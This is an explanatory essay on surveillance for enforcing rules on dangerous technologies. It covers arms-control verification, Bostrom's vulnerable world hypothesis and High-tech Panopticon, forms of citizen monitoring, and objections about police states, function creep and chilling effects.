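# Surveillance to enforce rules on dangerous technology, the risk of a police state, and proposals for monitoring by citizens

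## The dilemma and its terms

Governments restrict some technologies because their misuse could kill thousands or millions of people. Treaties limit nuclear weapons and ban biological ones, national laws control work with dangerous pathogens, and legislators have begun to write rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Enforcing these rules requires someone to watch for violations. This surveillance is also dangerous, because an agency that can monitor every laboratory, computer and home for forbidden work can also find out who meets whom, who talks to journalists and who is organising against the government. Proposals for enforcing rules on dangerous technology differ mainly in how they handle this dilemma, and several would have ordinary citizens do some of the monitoring.

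People check on one another all the time, usually without thinking about it. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, gives everyday examples: shoppers count their change, conductors check tickets, and tax offices check returns. The stakes are higher between rivals. If two states agree to give up a weapon and neither can see what the other does, a state that secretly keeps the weapon gains an advantage over one that keeps its promise. Each has a motive to cheat, if only from fear that the other has already started. A rule that nobody can check therefore tends to bind only those who would have behaved well without it. Checking also lets an honest party show that it has kept its word.

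### Detecting, deciding and acting

Enforcing a rule involves detecting, deciding, and acting. Detecting is getting evidence of a possible violation, deciding is judging whether the evidence amounts to one, and acting is doing something about it, from a warning to a prison sentence or a war. A train conductor does all three in half a minute when she sees that a passenger has no ticket, concludes that he has broken the rule, and fines him. When the rule concerns a dangerous technology, different people usually do these things, sometimes years apart.

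Arms-control specialists make much the same distinctions. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Edward Ifft uses "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for the political-level judgement of whether a party is keeping its obligations; enforcement comes after both. He adds that people commonly use "verification" for the first two together. Under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, inspectors could report an "ambiguity" but never a "violation". This made their visits less confrontational and allowed for the chance that evidence from other sources would change the assessment.

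Deciding whether a rule has been broken needs its own term, as a dispute over a radar station in Siberia shows. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to build large early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward. In the early 1980s the United States detected the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk, far inland. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf 2019) recounts that the Soviet government did not deny that the radar existed. It claimed that the station was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. The treaty had set up a commission where the two sides could argue, but no independent body to rule between them, so each government judged the evidence for itself.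 The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. The radar had little military value, and Podvig and Woolf attribute the outcome of such disputes mainly to politics.

A decision must also convince others if they are to act on it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes how the Reagan administration failed to persuade its allies that Soviet forces and their proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and how this failure damaged American credibility in later cases. Roberts suspects that some governments found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish anyone.

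In Iran the three acts have been entirely separate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in states that have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to build nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives the sequence of events. On 31 May 2025 the agency's head reported unresolved questions about undeclared nuclear material and activities. On 12 June the Board of Governors, made up of member states, found Iran in non-compliance. The next day Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June, though the agency's account does not link the attacks to the Board's finding. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks began and soon left the country, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. The agency had estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched up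 to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapon grade, at 440.9 kilograms. Military action removed nearly all of the agency's ability to detect violations, and it can no longer say where that uranium is. The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council only in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, and in November inspectors still had access to just one site, the Bushehr power plant.

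Failure to act can also have much more ordinary causes. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a tax department that used software to spot fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the flags.

The strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a violator only if he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gain. Iklé distinguished responses that merely restore the position before the agreement from responses that leave the violator worse off. If the injured side only restores the old position, the cheater's view, in Iklé's words as Roberts quotes them, is "heads you lose, tails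 we're even". Suppose a violator gains *G* if he escapes notice and loses *L* if inspectors catch him, which happens with probability *p*. His expected gain from cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. Better detection raises *p* but not *L*, so if the response only restores the old position, *L* remains zero and the violator still gains on average unless detection is certain.

A state, a company or the public can detect a possible violation, decide whether it broke the rules, or act on that decision. States detect with spy satellites, and members of the public can do so with their phones. *Surveillance deputies* (Brayne, Lageson and Levy, 2023) describes how New York's mayor asked residents in April 2020 to text in photographs of crowds that broke the rules on social distancing. Governments decide whether a treaty partner has cheated, a firm decides whether an order looks suspicious, and a jury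 of citizens decides whether a defendant is guilty. A state can act by imprisoning people and a supplier by refusing to sell, while some legal systems let private people sue over a violation or require them to help make arrests. A proposal to let citizens watch therefore settles only who detects, and may leave deciding and acting with whoever did them before.

### What an inspector has to see

How much surveillance a rule needs depends on what the forbidden activity requires. Uranium is an easy case because few plants can enrich it. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, whereas weapon-grade uranium usually contains over 90 per cent. Raising the share takes an enrichment plant, almost always one with large numbers of gas centrifuges. Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials,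 2024*, list 23 significant enrichment plants worldwide, in 14 states, not all of them running. Expansion does not change this much, since the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) mostly describes additions to existing plants. The plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, for example, is due to grow by nearly 30 per cent by 2030.

A small inspectorate can cover many sites. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that, by the agency's count, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 nuclear facilities. That equals about 38 people working every day of the year. They examine plants, stores and accounts, and hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry meets them.

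The method has gaps. Friess and colleagues report that North Korea is believed to run at least one enrichment plant besides the known one at Yongbyon, and the IAEA does not know precisely where one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants is. Enriched uranium is also much easier to hide than the plant that makes it. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", and the uranium enriched to 60 per cent that it has lost track of in Iran contains about ten times that amount.

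DNA made to order is a harder case. A laboratory that wants a particular stretch of DNA can send the sequence, a string of letters, to a specialist company, which builds the molecule and ships it. The customers include universities, hospitals, drug companies and start-ups, nearly all with harmless purposes, and there are far too many of them to inspect one by one. There are far fewer suppliers. To check an order, a supplier has to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and confirm that the buyer is a real laboratory. This places some of the burden on scientists, who must identify themselves and let an outsider read orders that may be commercially secret, but none on people who never order DNA. The checks become less effective if some suppliers skip them, or if laboratories turn to benchtop machines that make DNA on the spot.

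The hardest case is a hypothetical one in which someone finds a way to kill a great many people with things from an ordinary kitchen or garage. Inspectors would have no plant to visit and no specialist supplier to question, and sales records would be useless because everybody buys the goods. Ifft warns against loose talk of a "capability" to make biological weapons, since any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has one. In the hypothetical case, every household would have the capability. A violator would differ from his neighbours only in his intentions or in what he did in private, so to find him, inspectors would have to monitor homes, conversations and private messages.

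This case also leaves less time to catch a violation. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator whom Podvig and Woolf quote, told the US Senate in 1988 that a treaty on missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of catching the Soviet Union before it could deploy a force that mattered. Inspectors could miss the first few missiles and still catch the violation in time, but a kitchen method could kill a city the first time someone used it. Enforcement would have to rely on preventive policing, which stops illegal acts before anyone carries them out, whereas ordinary policing mostly punishes them afterwards. Ifft explains that the nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, prohibits only the explosion, and that evidence of preparations is not a legitimate ground for requesting an inspection.

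Watching everyone also produces many false positives, or alarms about people who have done nothing wrong. In a country of 100 million households, a detector that raises a false alarm for one innocent household in a thousand would produce about 100,000 false positives. If the country had only one real violator, an investigator answering any one alarm would have roughly one chance in 100,000 of finding him. At the same error rate, monitoring 23 enrichment plants would probably produce no false positives.

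The uranium and DNA cases have a chokepoint, which the kitchen case lacks. A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine or service that the dangerous activity requires, so watching it is enough. The burden of inspection then falls mostly on a few firms and governments, rather than on everybody. This works only if the activity truly depends on the scarce thing, and a chokepoint can disappear when someone invents a cheaper way around it. Much of the argument over AI is about whether the specialised chips that train and run the largest systems are such a chokepoint, and for how long.

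### What makes a police state

A police state is a country whose police and security services watch and punish the population with little check from courts, press or voters. People often use the term for any country with a great many cameras, but the narrower definition is more useful because extensive surveillance can still be subject to those checks. In many countries the tax office knows what nearly everyone earns, yet taxpayers can take it to court, newspapers can expose its abuses, and voters can remove the ministers in charge. A secret police that no judge dares to overrule can run a police state without any cameras, using paper files and informers.

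Surveillance and the loss of checks on power are separate, but each can increase the other. An agency that reads the messages of judges, reporters and opposition politicians can intimidate the people who are supposed to restrain it. People disagree about how often this happens and how well laws or technical design can prevent it.

A weak state is also dangerous. Bullock and colleagues use Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" between the "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to control, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order. A country that could not stop its citizens from making weapons of mass destruction would be too weak to remain in the corridor.

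### Three forms of citizen monitoring

In citizen monitoring, members of the public watch for violations, using equipment or data that the state does not have sole control over. The term covers three activities that affect the balance of power in quite different ways.

In one form of citizen monitoring, members of the public watch each other. Neighbours watch the street or post video of a stranger for others nearby to see. The practice is old and can be ugly. Brayne and colleagues describe "lantern laws" in eighteenth-century cities of the northern United States, which required Black residents to carry a lit lantern after dark and authorised white people to stop those who did not.

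In another form of monitoring, the public watches the powerful. This is called sousveillance, or watching from below, as when a passer-by films an arrest or researchers track what a government or company would prefer to keep quiet. The scholarly estimates by Friess and colleagues are similar. China stopped declaring its civilian plutonium to the IAEA after its figures for 2016, but outside experts still publish estimates of its stocks.

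Members of the public can also give information to the state. Brayne and colleagues call them "surveillance deputies" and trace the practice back to medieval England, where the frankpledge system required people to report one another's crimes or pay a collective penalty. States like the arrangement because it is cheap and reaches places that officials cannot. But people can also use it to pursue private grudges. When the Trump administration opened a hotline in 2017 for reports of crimes linked to immigrants, callers informed on former wives and business competitors, and one accused a woman of luring customers away from her ballroom dance studio.

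The same device can serve all three purposes. Amazon's Ring doorbell camera records whoever comes to the door, including police officers. Its owner can share a clip with neighbours through an app that had over 10 million users in 2020, or give it to the police. More than 2,000 American police departments have received such footage. Who receives the recording, and what they may do with it, matters more than who bought the camera. Citizen monitoring therefore does not guarantee protection against a police state, which may welcome neighbours informing on each other while it arrests anyone who films the police.

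Proposals for resolving the dilemma differ widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has set out a case for near-total state surveillance, based on his vulnerable world hypothesis, the claim that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Opponents reject this because they think such a power would be the greater danger. The writer David Brin would let everyone be watched, including officials. Other proposals would give the public a part in running sensors and checking treaties, pay people who report violations, or keep the monitoring official but build limits into it. The main disagreements are over how much monitoring is needed, for which AI is now the test case, and whether monitoring by citizens actually detects danger and restrains officials.

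## The argument for near-total surveillance

The best-known argument for watching nearly everyone starts from a weapon like the one in the kitchen example, which anyone could build from ordinary goods. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology can't be un-invented. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he credits luck rather than careful policy.

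### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example of that luck is nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he persuaded President Roosevelt to close every university physics department, the dismissed physicists would wonder what the secret was, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would find it independently.

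The government could try to remove the materials instead. Bostrom expects that it could ban glass production and seize batteries and magnets after a few cities had been destroyed, but that pieces of glass would remain for a long time and some people would have hidden supplies. He describes on-the-spot executions for possession, rewards for informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

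The energy involved did not rule out such a bomb. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity equal to the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale prices. The obstacle is getting the fissile material, and nobody could have known that before physicists understood fission.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom generalises from this case. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He uses that last term for the present world order and defines it by three features.

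The first feature is a limited capacity for preventive policing. No state can watch and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even by an act that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. The second is limited global governance, since no dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. The third is the variety of human motives. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

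Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's 8 billion people is 1.2 billion, which as a share of population is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the threshold well short of human extinction because he thinks a catastrophe of that size would be enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

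He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if the hypothesis is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because people might change the conditions that make it vulnerable.

### Which dangers surveillance would address

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance of citizens is central to only one of them.

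| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the damage | What watching citizens could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups with an easy means of mass destruction | Let police stop an attacker during preparation |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power could destroy its rival without suffering retaliation | States with strong incentives to attack | Little directly, and it might make conflict worse |
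| Type-2b | "Worse global warming": the climate reacts several times more strongly to emissions | Very many people, each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons | Usually little, because penalties afterwards are enough |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter | Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk | Almost nothing, because nobody is hiding a forbidden act |

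A Type-1 technology can be harder to make than the glass-and-battery bomb. Bostrom considers a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably escape if the weapon were a bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. But if it were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, one successful group could destroy civilisation, and he would expect that to happen within a few years. He notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

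A government with perfect control of its own citizens can still attack another country. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Better domestic surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that it would add to the danger. His proposed solution to conflicts between states is global governance strong enough to prohibit attacks and enforce the ban.

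The pathogen would require both remedies, because a single country that declined to monitor its people would leave everyone else exposed. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if the country is otherwise well governed and refuses because its constitution protects privacy. For dangers of this kind, surveillance would have to be worldwide, and someone would need the power to impose it on unwilling governments.

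### Why weaker measures fall short

Bostrom supports several gentler measures, but he argues that none works against every black ball. Secrecy only delays the spread of an idea that others can discover. Controlling materials works where there is a chokepoint, as with uranium, but would fail for common items like glass and batteries.

Bostrom considers deterrence inadequate because of the apocalyptic residual, even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. Likely detection and a heavy penalty deter ordinary violators, but a member of the residual hardly cares about the penalty, and if the police catch him only after the explosion, he already has what he wanted.

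Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. The reduction saves civilisation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one, a range that covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one power of ten. If every power of ten is equally likely, the chance that the required number falls in this range is about 10 per cent when the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and about 5 per cent when it spans six.

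Bostrom argues that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This can delay the danger, but it is not a lasting solution where attack remains easier than defence.

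### The High-tech Panopticon

The remaining option is preventive policing good enough to stop people whom no penalty deters. Bostrom illustrates it with an imaginary system, the High-tech Panopticon. The original Panopticon was a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham promoted from 1785. According to Scientific American's *Big Brother Sees All in the Technological Fishbowl*, an unseen jailer in a central tower could watch the prisoners at any time.

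In Bostrom's version everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software flags something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches and listens to the feed. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Someone who persists after repeated warnings may be arrested. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Wearers could not use encryption to hide what they do on a computer, since the cameras would record every screen and keyboard. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of other ways a government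 could use the system.

Bostrom also gives the system privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and name tags until an investigation requires them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In an endnote, Bostrom sketches a version in which an anonymised clip goes to 100 random citizens, and the authorities receive the full recording if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Citizens would then make part of the decision, but the people who run the system would still do the detecting and acting.

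Bostrom suggests that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is true depends on how GDP is measured, which he does not specify. In 2019, monitoring the population of about 7.7 billion would have cost roughly $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (a little under $90 trillion), but about 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. For 8 billion people the cost would be $1.12 trillion, so world GDP would have to exceed $112 trillion for the claim to hold. Growth and inflation have since brought GDP at market exchange rates to about that level.

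The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate of what the tags, network and staff would cost. A world average also doesn't show which countries could afford the system. In a country that produces $700 per person a year, it would take up a fifth of the economy.

At that price, Bostrom adds, the system would plausibly save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. Armstrong (2013) had already made this case for total surveillance in *Life in the fishbowl*. In the passage that Gizmodo reprinted, he predicts that few people would commit assault or burglary if they expected to be in handcuffs within minutes. Recordings would also help victims whose abusers have power over them, such as children or badly treated employees. Police could give up much of their power to search and question people on suspicion, since the recordings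 would usually show who was guilty. Armstrong also expected health officials to catch pandemics in their earliest stages. The Lowy Institute, summarising his essay, adds that states would have more reason to sign arms-control agreements because they could verify them. Armstrong did not claim that these benefits outweigh the harms.

A follow-up post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, describes what would have to change for surveillance to turn out well. If the police could detect every crime, society would have to repeal the laws it could not bear to see consistently enforced, starting with drug laws, and people would have to become more tolerant of each other's eccentricities. Governments could also give up many of their secrets. In the post's extreme example, officials who tracked every person and every gram of uranium could publish the plans of the atomic bomb, because nobody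 could build one unnoticed.

These benefits depend on using surveillance far more widely than Bostrom's safety argument justifies. He stresses that the hypothesis supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. A system limited to such acts would save little on ordinary policing. If it recovered its costs by also catching thieves, it would already be a general law enforcement tool, and a government could add more offences to its list.

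### False alarms and missed attackers

The accuracy of the software matters more than its price. Bostrom does not calculate how many errors the system would make, so the error rate used here is only illustrative. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would be more than 8,000 people out of 8 billion. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each day, it would raise 8 million false alarms daily, and the average person would set one off about every thousand days. If each of the 8,000 prepared one attack a year, there would be about 22 real alarms a day, or roughly one in every 365,000 alarms.

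Reviewers could handle that many alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, the work would take about 170,000 officers a day on eight-hour shifts. The version with citizen voters would require 800 million viewings a day, or an average of one clip per person every ten days.

The consequences for innocent people are harder to manage. Even if officers dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms, they would still investigate 80,000 innocent people every day. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been ruined, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions a policy of detaining anyone more than 1 per cent likely to try to destroy a city. In this example, an alarm raises the probability to only about one in 365,000, so officers would need much more evidence to reach 1 per cent.

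The system would also miss some attackers. If it caught 99.9 per cent of the 8,000, eight would get through. Eight people with bombs might destroy eight cities. Civilisation could survive that, but one person with the pathogen would be enough to devastate it. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), accept that if a technology were destructive and easy enough, even one person who evaded the network would be "completely unacceptable". Operators could make the software more sensitive, but it would then flag more innocent people.

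### Building the system before the danger appears

Bostrom doubts that a government that waited until someone discovered a black ball would have time to set up surveillance. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support. But a laboratory could publish a paper one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use the result for mass destruction. In a bad case, he thinks, governments would have only hours or days of warning. He also doubts that fear would make them act quickly, because both superpowers in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

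His answer is to build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. He concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a future ruler finds a system of oppression ready to use. He hopes to reduce the risk through structured transparency, which would require several independent parties to approve the system's use. He also argues that starting a well-meant project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one from starting in a crisis.

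But political support is likely to arrive too late. Bostrom and van der Merwe suggest that resistance to the tag might subside once a few major cities had been destroyed, and that without such evidence the political will might never appear. So if a danger gives no warning, the system has to exist before it appears, when voters have seen nothing that would persuade them to approve it. The operators would also have only hours to teach the software to recognise preparations that nobody had described when they built it. Bostrom acknowledges that success would depend on details such as how long the preparations take and whether they look different from harmless activity.

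Bostrom calls this a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning that it counts in favour but other reasons may outweigh it. He considers its strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also names several dangers of such measures and does not conclude whether they outweigh the case in favour. Press coverage has sometimes been less careful. After he spoke at a TED conference in April 2019, Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* reported that he had argued in favour of mass surveillance, and then quoted him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

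In practice, he advises starting with partial measures. He would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. He also favours background checks for staff in some laboratories and better systems for whistleblowers. Bostrom and van der Merwe also want to give the Biological Weapons Convention more money and the power to verify compliance. They warn that such measures cover only some of the possible dangers and may work only for a time.

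### Objections to the premises

One objection is that hardly anyone wants mass destruction. Most terrorists have political aims, so governments can sometimes deter them or bargain with them. The few people who want destruction for its own sake also need knowledge, materials and often helpers. Bostrom can grant most of this, because he assumes only one such person in a million and defines a Type-1 technology as easy to use. But his case for surveillance then depends heavily on whether such an easy and destructive technology will ever exist.

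In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the size of the residual is not fixed, because he proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people living under it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, an oppressive surveillance system could create some of the attackers it was meant to catch. A tenfold increase in the residual would matter more than a halving, because it would cover a full power of ten in the calculation above. However, a novel is weak evidence for the effect and no basis for estimating its size.

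Ćirković also thinks that drawing balls from an urn is a poor model of invention, because engineers build new technologies from existing ones in steps they can explain. He would have researchers map the possible technologies, identify the dangerous ones and leave them undeveloped. Bostrom partly agrees, and accepts that the metaphor needs adjusting, perhaps by giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, since nobody could slow dangerous technologies without some idea of which they are. An attacker could also use such a map to find dangerous technologies, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself produce hazardous information. Someone would still have to monitor laboratories to check that none was working on the forbidden technologies, but this is far less intrusive than watching everybody.

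Nielsen remarks that even without a ban, people will never discover most possible technologies, because there are far too many arrangements of matter and information to search. But he points out that weapon designers do not search at random, since they can better judge where to look as they learn more about nature. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each coated in a thin layer of oxide. Fire would be almost unknown there and would seem impossible until chemists understood a good deal about magnesium. After that, anyone could start a fire that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it.

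Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks many technology enthusiasts take this for granted. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern every technology that people might ever develop. Nielsen regards Bostrom's proposal as an extreme solution, best considered when the vulnerable world hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. If Bostrom is right about timing, it would be too late by then to start building the surveillance system.

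## The argument that surveillance is the greater danger

Bostrom's opponents think a worldwide surveillance system would do more harm than the attacks it prevented. Some argue on his own terms, comparing catastrophes rather than appealing to the ordinary value of privacy. Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*, attributes over 100 million civilian deaths in the twentieth century to totalitarian governments, including about 65 million in Maoist China, 25 million under the Nazis and 20 million in the Soviet Union. He uses "totalitarian" to describe a police state that also tries to remake how people think and live.

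Those deaths fall well short of the 1.2 billion in Bostrom's definition of devastation, but each of these governments controlled only part of the world. At least one government has passed his 15 per cent threshold within its own population. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved around a fifth of Cambodia's people, perhaps more, in under four years.

A surveillance system could go wrong in several separate ways, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another.

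### Capture by a bad government

The officials who set up a surveillance system do not choose who will run it later. Before the Second World War, Dutch authorities recorded religion in their population register for ordinary administrative reasons. After the invasion of 1940, the German occupiers used the register to find Jews. They killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with roughly 40 per cent in Belgium and a quarter in France. Historians cite the register as one of several reasons for the difference.

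Bostrom illustrates "turnkey totalitarianism" by quoting the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that police may switch on only with a warrant. Governments might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone who did not respect it came to power.

Even a small yearly risk of such a person taking control adds up over time. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, it is about 39 per cent over fifty years and 63 per cent over a century. A system that guards against dangerous inventions has no natural end date, because people keep inventing things. Courts and elections can lower the yearly risk, but the system probably raises it by making control of the government more valuable.

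People who want mass destruction would also have a reason to join the monitoring service, since someone who can no longer build a weapon unseen might do more damage from a job there. The supervisors in Bostrom's proposal could catch a rogue officer, but they offer little protection against whoever commands them.

An organised group could take control of a monitoring agency without a coup, much as farmers in many countries win subsidies at a net cost to the public because they are better organised than most taxpayers. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the problem of states using catastrophic weapons "trivial", because the authority could simply prohibit it, but the authority might choose not to. It might also keep the dangerous technology for itself. Bostrom mentions that a global authority might hold nuclear weapons as a buffer against anyone who tried to rebuild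 them.

### Drift to ordinary offences and opinions

Surveillance can spread beyond its original purpose even under decent officials. Once the cameras, software and staff are in place, monitoring for another offence costs very little, and the public sees the benefit at once in solved burglaries and rescued children. Hardly anyone notices when a catastrophe is prevented, so managers defending a budget would have good reason to cite ordinary arrests.

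In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 governs covert surveillance by public bodies, from the intelligence services to local councils. In 2008 Poole Borough Council used it to follow a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful, and Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval first. The checks worked, but only after the family had learned of the surveillance and complained.

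Many governments already treat blasphemy, insulting the head of state or holding an unlicensed demonstration as crimes, although these bans lack the near-universal support that a ban on destroying cities has. A worldwide surveillance system run by national governments would give all of them the same tools, and some could use them to enforce these laws. Putting one central body in charge could restrain the worst governments, but it would concentrate power further, so the harm would be greater if that body were captured.

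Bostrom limits his argument to acts that a very large majority condemns, but the same equipment could be used against other acts. Software that can recognise someone assembling a bomb can also recognise someone painting a placard. Majority condemnation is also a weak safeguard. For much of the twentieth century, large majorities in many countries condemned homosexuality. Opinion changed partly because some people broke the law in private for decades and then began to speak openly, and perfect enforcement would have caught them before they did.

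### Conformity under good rulers

Surveillance would change how everybody else behaved even if officials pursued only real bomb-makers. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need "intellectual privacy" to form new ideas, because they try out unpopular thoughts in reading and private talk before they are ready to defend them. He thinks surveillance pushes them towards "the mainstream and the boring". Bostrom accepts much of this. He expects that people who believe everything is on the record may become more guarded, and that an intolerant majority could leave people with unusual beliefs nowhere to hide. Keeping the surveillance secret would not solve the problem for long, because secret programmes leak.

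In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents about the US National Security Agency's collection of internet data, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) examined monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about 20 per cent after the disclosures, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Readers were apparently avoiding articles, such as the one on al-Qaeda, that they could legally read.

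The study has no randomly chosen control group, and interest in terrorism follows the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised readership just before the disclosures, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Penney found no similar drop in other groups of articles, so a general decline in Wikipedia use is an unlikely explanation. But this does not fully rule out a decline in readership caused by less news about terrorism.

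Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied a much harsher system in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and almost 190,000 unofficial informers in 1989, in a country of some 16 million people. The density of informers varied, partly because district offices set their own policies. The researchers compared neighbouring counties that were otherwise similar but came under different district offices. In surveys taken after reunification, people from the more heavily watched counties trusted other people and public institutions less. They also earned less, were more likely to be unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves.

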